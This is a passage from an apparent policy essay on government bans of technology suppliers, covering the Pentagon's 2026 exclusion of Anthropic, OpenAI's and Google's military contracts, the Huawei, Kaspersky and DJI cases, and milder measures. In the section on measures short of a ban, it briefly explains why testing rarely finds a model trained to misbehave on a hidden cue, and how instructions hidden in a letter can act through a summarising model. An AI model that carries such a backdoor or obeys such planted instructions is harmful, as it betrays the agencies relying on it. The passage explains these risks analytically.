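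The contract lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes" and ties the limits to existing law and policy. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where a law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Where no rule requires human control, that clause doesn't forbid the models from directing the weapons. OpenAI argued that the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published wording gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. This supports OpenAI's reading for that directive, but not for the surveillance laws the contract names.

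OpenAI put more weight on technical control. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It operates its own safety software, including classifiers it can update, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances stay involved.

On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clearer term, under which the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", including surveillance that relies on personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Because the term covers only intentional use, it does not address Amodei's worry that a model might collect more about Americans than its user meant it to.

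Within three days of the ban, the Pentagon had agreed in writing to an OpenAI limit much like one it had banned Anthropic for keeping. It may have accepted OpenAI's limits because OpenAI presented them as restatements of the law, and the Pentagon had always said the law should set the limits. Or it may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to its public defiance, as Judge Lin later found. Either way, a developer that wants to keep a restriction has reason to describe it as existing law and to negotiate quietly.

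Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press and is quoted in the ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Each company had a commercial interest in its own account. But OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had, because it can run and update classifiers while the Pentagon is using its models.

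The agreement is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's later reasoning. If a supplier is a risk because it can withhold a function, OpenAI's live classifiers are a better example of that risk than a contract term Anthropic had no means of enforcing.

OpenAI also told the government that it should not designate Anthropic, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms. OpenAI had already signed, so it risked little by doing this. The requests still served its interests, because OpenAI may one day want to refuse something itself.

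### Google and the other suppliers

xAI had accepted lawful use without further limits before the ban, so the ban cannot explain its decision. Google is a better test, because it signed two months later, on 27 April. Its agreement allows "any lawful government purpose", according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). An anonymous source described a shared understanding that the models should not serve domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But the contract gives Google no veto over how the government uses them (Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*).

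On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on its classified networks. The eight included OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, the start-up Reflection and SpaceX, which had bought xAI (DefenseScoop, 2026), but not Anthropic.

This is what the model predicts, but it is weak evidence that the penalty was the reason. These companies may have wanted the work anyway, and several already sold a lot to the Pentagon. Fortune (2026) noted that Google could now argue that refusing such terms carried serious legal and business risks, but that doesn't show that those risks motivated Google. Better evidence would be a developer that firmly refused the clause before February and accepted it afterwards, but none seems to have said publicly that it did so.

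The Pentagon's new suppliers also change its next negotiation with a developer. In June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune (2026)). Threatening to walk away gives a developer little bargaining power when the customer has seven other suppliers. But such a customer also has less need to punish a developer that refuses its terms, because it can use another supplier.

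### Employees, contractors and speech

Google let its Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of employees protested in 2018 against its work on the military programme, which was behind the targeting system that later used Claude. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that more than 560 employees published a letter in 2026, hours before news of the deal broke. Google went ahead with the deal and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

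Google had less to lose in 2018, when it gave up one contract, than in 2026, when it had just seen the government try to cut a rival off from every military contractor. Other things had changed too, including the number of competitors ready to take its place, so the threat of a ban may explain only part of the difference between the two protests. A letter also puts little pressure on a company unless the company expects its signers to leave.

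Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in court. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* quotes their view that today's AI cannot "safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". Judge Lin counted 38 of them and noted their warning that the government's actions would discourage professional debate among the people who best understand the technology. Microsoft, which owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, filed a brief asking her to block the measures temporarily. Less than two months later it signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, evidently finding it much easier to support Anthropic in public than to take the same stand.

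Four trade associations argued to the D.C. Circuit on 22 April that technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government work is worth the risk if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a finding of supply chain risk (TechNet, *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner*, 2026). They reported that some members had found no good substitute for Claude in parts of their work, and that some would need at least six months to replace it.

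Nine days later the Pentagon announced its eight agreements, so the biggest suppliers were not rushing to leave. Small firms may behave differently, since they have fewer lawyers and less to gain. Those that left would also be hard to count, because a company rarely announces that it has decided not to bid. The associations had an interest in predicting that many firms would leave, and their brief gives no number of firms that had left.

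A contractor that has just spent six months removing one model will ask whether the next developer might also fall out with the government. It may prefer a developer whose models carry no restrictions that could lead to a dispute, even if the contractor's own managers approve of such restrictions. The ban would then penalise other developers that restrict how their models are used, including those the government has never threatened.

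Lin's ruling on free speech drew on both groups' briefs. The legal test was whether the government's actions would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and the government did not dispute that they would. Because the test concerns likely effects, Lin did not need to measure how many people had gone quiet. OpenAI, Microsoft and dozens of researchers criticised the designation openly. The people most likely to have kept silent are those with less protection, such as a manager at a small contractor that depends on one Pentagon programme.

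### How Anthropic fared

Anthropic grew very fast after the ban. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the start of June, according to Particle News. In late May it raised $65 billion from investors. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, put its value at $965 billion. Rao had warned in March that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence, but these figures suggest any damage was brief.

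A $3 billion loss would have been only about 6 percent of the June figure. Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned without the ban, so we can't conclude that it did no harm. Lin had also blocked the broadest measures after less than four weeks, before most customers had to make an expensive decision. And Anthropic had more demand than its computers could easily handle, so when one customer left, it could probably sell the same capacity to another. A developer with spare capacity would have lost more revenue with each customer that left.

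Anthropic described the damage differently to different audiences. On 5 March, Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation left the "vast majority" of customers unaffected. Four days later, Anthropic's executives told the court that billions were at stake. Both statements can be true, because Amodei was describing the narrow letter Anthropic had received, while the executives also counted Hegseth's post and customers' fears. Still, Anthropic had good reason to reassure its customers and to convince the judge that the harm was serious.

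In October Anthropic had a third audience, prospective investors. In its prospectus, which Reuters saw early that month, Anthropic warned of possible "material revenue losses or business disruptions" from the February orders and the designation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also warned that the government might restrict its models again, as it had in June. When the filing became public on 26 October, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also warned that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, however the litigation ends.

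Companies list risks in an IPO prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus don't show that the losses happened. *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue. That figure excludes sales to contractors, but it helps explain how Anthropic could afford to refuse.

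Anthropic also kept ties in Washington. Parts of the government went on using Mythos, and on 17 April Amodei discussed further collaboration on it with senior White House officials, according to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### What is left of the threat

How well a threat deters developers depends on how likely they think the government is to carry it out and how much they expect to lose if it does. The Anthropic case raised the expected likelihood and lowered the expected loss. Before February, a developer might have put the chance of such a penalty at 5 percent, since the government had never publicly designated an American company. If it feared a $3 billion loss, its expected penalty was $150 million. Now it might put the chance at 50 percent but expect to lose only $300 million, because the courts have confined the ban to the Pentagon's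 own systems, which leaves the expected penalty at $150 million.

Those numbers are invented, and the balance will differ between companies. SpaceX told its own investors that good relations with US agencies were critical to its business, so it would have far more to fear from a ban than Anthropic. A start-up that sells mainly to defence contractors might run out of money before a judge could help it. Even a rich developer has to consider the months its executives would spend in court.

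The threat of a ban probably puts the least pressure on large companies with many private customers, whose models the Pentagon most wants. Smaller suppliers that depend on government work face the most pressure, but their refusal would cause little inconvenience.

### The argument for firm exclusion

Many people would welcome a lesson that made developers less willing to refuse lawful military uses. A handful of companies make the most capable models, and if they can choose which of those uses to allow, their terms of service start to work like laws written by unelected people. Congress can forbid a kind of surveillance or weapon, so a company that forbids one when Congress has not is overruling Congress.

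From this point of view, joint refusal would be the worst outcome, because a group of private companies would be setting defence policy by agreement. Competition protects democratic control by making joint refusal hard to sustain.

There is also a practical case for being firm early. Each supplier's exceptions may look reasonable alone, but an officer who uses eight models cannot remember eight sets of exceptions in a crisis. If the Pentagon had quietly accepted Anthropic's limits, other developers might have asked for their own. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. After a visible exclusion, every developer can know which limits the department will not accept before soldiers come to depend on its product. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the D.C. Circuit's April order "a resounding victory for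 military readiness" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

This is a good argument for the "all lawful uses" clause, and for excluding from military systems, including those that contractors build, any supplier that rejects it. It does not justify penalizing the supplier's other business. Even AFPI accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and a company is not really free to decline if it loses its private customers for doing so.

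Since 1994, Congress has required agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and these purchases traditionally use commercial terms, as the trade associations told the D.C. Circuit. The Pentagon can ask for different terms, but a supplier that proposes its own is acting within a system Congress designed.

A heavy penalty can also hurt the military by discouraging developers from being honest about their models' weaknesses. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because Claude was not reliable enough to control them. A developer usually knows more than its customers about where its model fails. If raising such a doubt might cost it billions, it has a reason to sign the clause and say as little as possible, and the Pentagon may discover the problem in combat. The Pentagon could enforce the same rule by declining to buy the product, which would give developers a much weaker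 reason to hide what they know.

### When no concession will help

The model assumes that a developer can avoid the penalty by accepting the government's terms. Kaspersky and DJI could not, because the government objected mainly to another state's power over them. In the model's terms, the penalty gave them no reason to choose one course over another, because they faced it whatever they did.

Kaspersky and DJI both tried concessions. In October 2017, a month after the DHS directive, Kaspersky promised to let outside experts inspect its source code, and it later moved much of its customers' data processing from Russia to Switzerland. DJI stopped American users from uploading their flight records to its servers in 2024, and the next year it repeatedly asked US agencies to begin the security review that Congress had ordered. Both companies also went to court, but none of these efforts lifted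 an American ban.

The concessions may still have helped sales by reassuring customers in countries that had not banned the products. When the Commerce Department closed the rest of the American market to Kaspersky, the company left. DJI has kept fighting its listing. Other Russian and Chinese suppliers could learn from these cases to sell elsewhere or move their headquarters, but not how to gain the US government's trust.

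OpenAI's experience suggests that an American developer can still protect itself by signing. But the government weakened that impression in California by arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a model regardless of what it had signed. If other developers believed that signing would not protect them, the threat of a ban would give them less reason to sign.

The government has also been inconsistent about whether Anthropic could still reach an agreement with it. The trade associations' brief cites a CNBC report from April in which Trump called a Pentagon deal "possible". In June, Hegseth wrote that the department had thrown the company out "forever". A permanent ban may frighten Anthropic's rivals more than a temporary one, but it gives Anthropic no reason to concede anything.

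## What bans do to competition between states

Kaspersky, Huawei and DJI come from countries that the United States regards as rivals, so a ban on any of them can also shift the balance between the United States and the rival. It might weaken a company the rival depends on. But it might also push the rival to build what it used to buy, lead it to ban something in return, or make allies of the banning country reluctant to depend on it.

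Most of the evidence on whether a ban weakens a company or spurs it on comes from Huawei. That evidence is easy to misread because people often use "the Huawei ban" to mean two different US policies. The first was a set of vendor bans, which from 2018 stopped US government agencies, and later many phone companies, from buying Huawei's products. The second was an export control, which restricted what Huawei itself could buy. In May 2019 the US government added Huawei to the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign companies that may not receive American technology without a licence.

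### Huawei's decline and recovery

| | Before the chip cut-off | Lowest point | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 891 billion yuan (2020) | 637 billion yuan (2021) | 881 billion yuan (2025) |
| Share of world smartphone shipments | 20% (2019) | Almost zero | 4% (late 2024) |
| Share of world smartphone chips | 16% (spring 2020) | Zero (spring 2022) | 4% (early 2025) |
| Share of world telecoms equipment | 29% (early 2018) | No large fall | 31% (early 2025) |

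Huawei's revenue was 721 billion yuan in 2018, the year Congress barred federal agencies from buying its equipment, and kept rising for two more years. Revenue then fell 29 percent in 2021, according to The Standard's *Huawei posts 2.2 percent growth in annual revenue*.

The export controls fit the timing of such a late fall much better than the purchasing bans, which can hardly explain it. Temporary licences had softened the controls, but in August 2020 the Commerce Department ended those licences and tightened its rules on foreign factories that used American technology to make Huawei's chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made Huawei's best chips, could no longer supply it. Huawei's phone business collapsed, as the market shares in ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) show. ITIF is a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. Part of the lost revenue is due to Huawei's sale of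 Honor, its cheaper phone brand, in November 2020 to free the brand from the controls.

Huawei returned to advanced phones in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made the phone's main chip with a level of precision that American rules were meant to prevent Chinese factories from achieving. By 2025 Huawei's revenue was the second highest in its history.

Huawei's recovery has been incomplete. It now sells its phones mainly in China, and over the five years after 2020 it took in about 730 billion yuan (roughly $100 billion) less than it would have if its revenue had stayed at the 2020 level.

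### Telling the two measures apart

*Who Bears the Costs of Technology Sanctions?*, by Elsas-Nicolle, Li and Verboven, is the clearest attempt to isolate the effect of the export controls, using phone sales in the United States and 26 European countries. Huawei's share of the American phone market averaged 1.2 percent, so an American purchasing ban could not have reduced its phone sales by much. In Europe its share had reached 23.2 percent in 2019. After the Entity List decision, Huawei's new models could not come with Google's apps, such as Maps and the Play store, and Huawei expected to run out of 5G chips.

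The researchers compared Huawei with Xiaomi and other Chinese brands that the controls did not target, over the nine quarters before the decision and the five after. Relative to those brands, Huawei's sales fell by 74.1 percent and its prices by 19.5 percent. A shortage of parts would have pushed prices up, so the fall in both suggests that customers wanted the phones less.

The sales estimate is larger than the actual fall in Huawei's quarterly sales, which was about 30 percent between spring 2019 and spring 2020, from 10.6 million phones to 7.4 million. This is partly because the estimate is measured against competitors, and Xiaomi was growing. The researchers acknowledge that it may also include customers put off by the accusations of spying. An earlier paper, *Threats, Bans, and Competition* (Elsas-Nicolle, 2025), found that Huawei kept its European market share at first and lost it only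 after it was forced to switch to its own operating system in 2021. The two papers disagree about how quickly the damage came, but both attribute it to lost technology and a damaged reputation.

The same model estimates that European consumers lost about $1.31 billion because Huawei's phones were worse, while American consumers lost almost nothing. Most of Huawei's lost sales went to Samsung, Xiaomi and other Android phone makers, and Apple gained only a little.

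Export controls seem to have hurt other Chinese companies too. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones. Listing cut revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent. It had no clear effect on the financial ratios used to predict whether a company will survive, so the typical listed company shrank but stayed in business.

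The purchasing bans mainly targeted telecoms equipment, so that market is the best test of them. Huawei's share of the world market was slightly higher in early 2025 than in early 2018. Even outside China it led with 21 percent, ahead of Nokia's 17 and Ericsson's 16, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*. In the first half of 2026 its share outside China rose further, while Nokia and Ericsson together lost about three percentage points (IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates*).

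Purchasing bans did little to weaken Huawei, partly because it had little American business to lose. Such bans do more damage when other countries copy them, and many did not. ITIF counted 12 countries that ban Huawei from their 5G networks and 10 that have kept it out without a ban. But 3.2 billion people outside China live in countries, including nine American allies, whose 5G networks use its equipment. The sales Huawei lost to the bans went largely to Swedish and Finnish companies, because no large American company makes complete mobile networks. The bans may still have made the affected networks safer, which was their stated purpose.

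### Building what it could no longer buy

ITIF argues that the export controls backfired by making Huawei more innovative. In 2019 American companies accounted for a third of Huawei's expenses. Huawei says it has since replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards, and its HarmonyOS operating system runs on more than a billion devices.

All this happened after the controls, but that doesn't prove the controls caused it. ITIF itself says Huawei had been preparing since 2012, the year the House Intelligence Committee urged American companies not to use its equipment, so some of the replacement would have happened anyway. The early start also suggests that a government can prompt a company to prepare just by voicing suspicion, years before it imposes controls.

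Building substitutes is also expensive. Huawei now has to pay engineers to develop things that its competitors buy ready-made. In the first half of 2026 it spent 121 billion yuan on research and development, or 25.9 percent of its revenue (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). That was about 24 billion more than a year earlier. Its profit fell by 13.4 billion over the same period, partly because memory chips had become more expensive, and its operations used more cash than they brought in (Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Huawei, with an eye on self-reliance, ploughs 25% of revenue into R&D*).

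Studies of other Chinese companies disagree about whether controls spur research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2007 American rule that restricted exports of certain goods with military uses. Companies that had been importing those goods raised their research spending by 49.1 percent and their patenting by 41.3 percent. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no such rise among companies on the Entity List between 2015 and 2022. Albertson and colleagues, however, cite four other papers that found more innovation after listing. The 2007 rule blocked particular goods, which gave companies a clear idea of what to invent. The Entity List can cut a company off from almost everything American at once, and a company that has just lost half its revenue may have little to spend on research.

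Bans appear to spur foreign competitors most strongly in AI chips. Huawei's chairman said in February 2026 that developers had trained 43 leading AI models on its Ascend chips (CnTechPost's *Huawei's 2025 revenue exceeds $127.6 billion* (2026)). In December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives because of new American restrictions, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). Controls on Nvidia's exports give Chinese chipmakers customers they might never have won in open competition.

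Chinese companies are switching to domestic chips because they have to. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes companies worried about what the US restrictions will do to their AI businesses. The restrictions can help China's chipmakers while holding back its model developers, perhaps for years, until domestic chips are good and plentiful enough.

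American suppliers also lose customers. ITIF estimates that they lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. *Navigating Targeted Sanctions* (Bai and Li, 2026) tracked the profitability of 545 American companies, both Huawei suppliers and comparable firms, and found no significant average loss among the suppliers. Those with many other customers tended to leave Huawei and did about as well as their peers. Suppliers can lose sales to Huawei without becoming less profitable, since a chipmaker that loses one buyer can often sell to another. But another study, described by Albertson and colleagues, found that American suppliers of newly restricted Chinese companies lost profits, jobs and market value.

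### Chinese restrictions on American products

In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying its products. The regulator published no technical evidence. The decision came seven months after the United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips, and many observers took it as a response. Chinese buyers could get similar memory from South Korean and domestic companies, so the ban did China little harm. It hurt Micron more. In October 2025 Reuters reported that the company planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because the business had never recovered.

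In January 2026 the Chinese government told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Officials feared that the software could collect sensitive data and send it abroad, according to Fox Business' *China bans dozen US and Israeli cybersecurity firms over national security concerns*. The United States had made much the same argument against Kaspersky. A directive described by The Edge Singapore gave companies until the middle of the year to switch to Chinese products. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms React to China’s Reported Software Ban* noted that nobody knew how many companies had received the order, and that China has more than 5,000 security firms of its own.

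China has tended to ban products it can replace. It therefore loses little by retaliating, and its retaliation is hard to distinguish from industrial policy, because the same ban punishes an American company and gives its customers to a Chinese one. A ban may also respond to a real risk. In March 2026 Chinese state companies and agencies received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had just become popular (The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026)). A program that can read files and carry out tasks by itself would worry bank security staff in any country.

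China has had little need to retaliate by banning American AI developers, and a formal ban on Claude would change almost nothing. Since 2023 China has required companies to register chatbots before offering them to the public, and no American model seems to have been approved. OpenAI also chooses not to offer ChatGPT in China, and Anthropic refuses to serve companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate, according to RTÉ.

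Chips are different because Chinese developers badly want Nvidia's. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. A year later Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US government had approved sales (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). Both governments were discouraging the trade, so it is hard to say how much of Nvidia's loss is retaliation.

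### What allies did

The February 2026 ban on Anthropic did not stop foreign customers from using Claude. No allied government seems to have bought, built or banned anything because of it.

The June 2026 export order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models. It made no exception for Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy or Japan, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models. A critic quoted in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) said the order stopped allied governments from using the models when they were supposed to be strengthening their cyber defences.

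The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). It had some reason to complain, because the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, lost its access while American companies such as Cisco and Dragos kept an earlier preview version of Mythos, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

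Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). European data centres alone would not have helped in June, because the order applied to foreigners wherever they were. Europe would have been protected only if the company, or at least its models, had been beyond the reach of American law. The US government could use the same export powers to stop the company or its models from moving there.

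The order also strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run without another government's permission. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, described these calls as a global push. But governments had committed a lot of money before June:

- Canada set aside C$2 billion for domestic AI computing in 2024.
- The EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres in February 2025.
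- Britain promised up to £500 million for a sovereign AI unit in 2025.
- South Korea chose five teams to build national models in August 2025.
- France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with the French developer Mistral in January 2026.

None of these can be a reaction to what the United States did to Anthropic, and no government seems to have announced a new budget in direct response to the June order. The lack of new budgets is only weak evidence that the order did no harm, because budgets take a long time to prepare and the order ended after 18 days. Even a short cutoff can make a ministry worry about another one when it is choosing a system it will use for ten years. Switching to another American developer would not remove that worry, since OpenAI limited its newest model at the government's request that same month.

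### Where Chinese models are spreading

An organisation that fears being cut off can download an open-weight model, and many of the best are Chinese. TechCentral.ie reports that the gap between Chinese and American models is steadily narrowing, and CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind American models. Such comparisons usually leave out models that American developers have built but not released, so China may be further behind than they suggest.

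Adoption of Chinese models has been strongest where American products are unavailable or expensive. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 56 percent of the market in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. But richer countries use Chinese models too. Singapore's national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025 as the basis for a model of South-East Asian languages. The German manufacturer Siemens has used Chinese models openly, according to a columnist quoted by Forkast.

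American companies have also adopted Chinese models, to save money. TechCentral.ie reports that Coinbase and Shopify have deployed models such as Qwen 3 and GLM 5.2, and that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. American customers had little reason to fear an export order, so price explains their choice better than distrust of Washington does. Singapore's decision also came before either action against Anthropic. The June order may have sped up adoption abroad, but no figures seem to separate its effect from a trend that was already strong.

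China could also cut off foreign users. In July 2026 its commerce ministry talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including open-source ones (Fortune, 2026). An ally that switched from Claude to Qwen would no longer risk losing its model overnight, because it would keep the copy it had downloaded, but it might never receive the next version and could gradually fall behind.

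### Whether banning an American developer helps China

Senator Gillibrand called Anthropic's designation a gift to America's adversaries. Her conclusion follows if these premises are true:

1. For some important work, the banned developer's models are better than the substitutes.
2. The ban keeps the government from using them for that work, or slows the developer down.
3. The rival state suffers no similar loss.

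The first premise was probably true for cybersecurity in spring 2026, when an American official thought no other model matched Mythos. It is much less certain for the Pentagon's other work, where substitutes from OpenAI and xAI took over within months.

The designation of Anthropic did little harm to the United States in a competition that also depends on chips, electricity and engineers. The Pentagon lost some working time and had to pay for the switch away from Anthropic. But the National Security Agency used Mythos while the designation was in force, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between February and June.

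The third premise is mostly true. The Chinese government has not expelled one of its own leading developers from its military systems in a public dispute, though the chip shortage has held its developers back. Anthropic already refused Chinese customers, so China could not gain by buying from the supplier the Pentagon had dropped.

On this evidence, the February ban helped China very little. The argument that bans help China is stronger for the June order, which took a product away from allies. One market analyst told Fortune that cutting off the two models was "a great move for China", because it seemed to vindicate the country's long effort to become self-sufficient in technology. But the order did not last long enough to move many customers.

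The Pentagon's supporters can reply that depending on a supplier's consent is itself a weakness. If a developer can decide which missions its model will assist, commanders have to plan around the developer's views as well as the enemy. An enemy who knows what the model refuses to do can exploit those refusals. The Chinese military has less to fear from its own suppliers, because the legal power that makes Huawei risky for foreigners also leaves Chinese companies little prospect of refusing their government.

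This reply is strongest when a model has learned to refuse and the military cannot easily replace it. The Pentagon was close to that position when Claude was the only model in its classified cloud, and that dependence justified finding other suppliers quickly. But once the Pentagon had several suppliers, no single developer's refusal could stop an operation.

The ban may do more harm to the argument American diplomats have made to allies, that they should avoid Huawei because a Chinese company cannot refuse its government's demands. In February 2026 an American company refused its government's demands, and the government threatened to compel it and then tried to cut it off from every military contractor. American courts blocked most of those measures, which is a real difference between the two countries. But foreign governments deciding whose AI to buy may notice the threat more than the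 court ruling six months later.

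## Measures short of a ban

Britain inspected Huawei's code for ten years before it ordered phone companies to remove the equipment. Governments that distrust a supplier have several options short of a ban, and most of them spare users the cost of replacing the product. The grounds for distrust are capability (what someone could do through the product), compulsion (a state's power to make the supplier help) and intent (the wish to do harm). Most of these measures limit capability, because a customer can change how it uses a product much more easily than it can change the laws that bind the supplier or the supplier's intentions.

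### The options, from mildest to most severe

A supplier loses nothing if its product passes a government test. Testing reduces worries about capability, but it is much better at finding accidental flaws than planted ones. If a model goes wrong on one prompt in a thousand, a tester who tries 10,000 typical prompts will almost certainly notice. If someone has trained the model to misbehave only on a cue that appears in one prompt in a million, the same test has about a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw. The tester also has to start again with every new version.

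Using several suppliers protects an agency from losing a tool because of a foreign government's order, a supplier's objections on principle or a faulty update. But it can make spying easier. If each of two suppliers has an independent 2 percent chance of cutting off service in a given year, the chance that both do so that year is 0.04 percent. But if both hold the same data and each has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 4 percent.

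An agency can also write continued service into the contract. It might require a year's notice before the supplier withdraws a model, or have a third party hold a copy of the weights and release it if the supplier stops providing service. Such terms make it expensive for a supplier to walk away over a disagreement, but they offer little protection when a government orders it to stop, since it has to obey regardless of what it has promised its customers. No service guarantee would have let Anthropic keep Fable 5 running for foreign customers after the June 2026 export order.

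Running the model on government servers, with no access for the supplier, takes away more of the supplier's ability to interfere. The supplier can't read the prompts or switch the model off, so a foreign state gains nothing by giving the supplier orders about that copy. Claude Gov came close to this arrangement. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything, according to undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But the model keeps whatever behavior it learned in training, and the agency has to pay for the hardware and staff. The copy also goes out of date, and each new version gives the supplier another chance to tamper with the model.

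Limiting a product to low-risk systems makes any harm smaller, whatever its cause. The Pentagon already sorts cloud systems into "impact levels", and in June 2025 Claude received authorisation for levels 4 and 5, which cover the most sensitive unclassified work. Connections between systems weaken such limits. A model that only summarises incoming post can still do damage if an attacker hides instructions in a letter and someone pastes the summary into a more sensitive system.

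If none of this is enough, the agency can buy from another supplier. The first supplier loses the sale but can bid again, and the agency doesn't have to prove anything about that supplier's capability or intent. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued in May that the government could simply choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, Bloomberg Government reported. Switching suppliers doesn't work when the product arrives inside a contractor's software, or when there is no good substitute, as in the Pentagon's classified cloud last February.

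The most severe option is a ban with waivers or an end date. Like a permanent ban, it can respond to all three grounds for distrust. An end date means officials must justify the ban again to extend it. This makes most sense when they worry about a supplier's intent, since managers leave and disputes end. It suits worries about compulsion by a foreign state less well, because the state's power over its companies is unlikely to end by a set date. The drawback of waivers is that they go to the users who depend on the product most, who may also be the users an enemy most wants to reach.

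### Britain's Huawei inspection centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Oxfordshire in 2010. Huawei paid for it, but its staff worked independently of the company and could read the source code of equipment sold to British phone companies. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by a senior British cyber security official, reported on the centre every year.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's early reports were reassuring. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised the government that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". But in its report for 2017–18, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board could give "only limited assurance".

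The inspectors could not be sure that the source code they read matched the compiled software running on the equipment. To check, an inspector compiles the source and compares the result with what the company ships, but Huawei's way of building its software made this very difficult. The centre had studied four products in depth, and with help from Huawei's engineers it got the check to work for one of them, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The software shipped for the other three could have contained a backdoor that was missing from the code the inspectors had read.

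The 2019 report found "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. Huawei's programmers used functions known to be unsafe and suppressed warnings from security tools, according to Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019). In *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the law firm Skadden called the report the most detailed public criticism of Huawei's security by any government so far. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* records that by the 2020 report the centre had become more capable, and that auditors from Ernst & Young had no major concern about its independence. But the board could still give only limited assurance, because only Huawei could fix the flaws the inspectors found.

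In January 2020, when these flaws were already public, the British government restricted Huawei instead of banning it. Huawei could supply up to 35 percent of the equipment at the edge of a 5G network, but nothing in the core or near sensitive sites such as nuclear plants. In May the United States tightened its export controls on chips for Huawei. Britain's cyber security agency concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and that the agency could no longer be confident of managing the risk. The government ordered the removal of Huawei's equipment in July. American officials and many of the governing party's own MPs had been pressing for a ban, so the chips may not have been the only reason.

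The American chip rules meant that Huawei's products would change too often to be inspected. AI developers can cause the same difficulty just by releasing a new model every few months.

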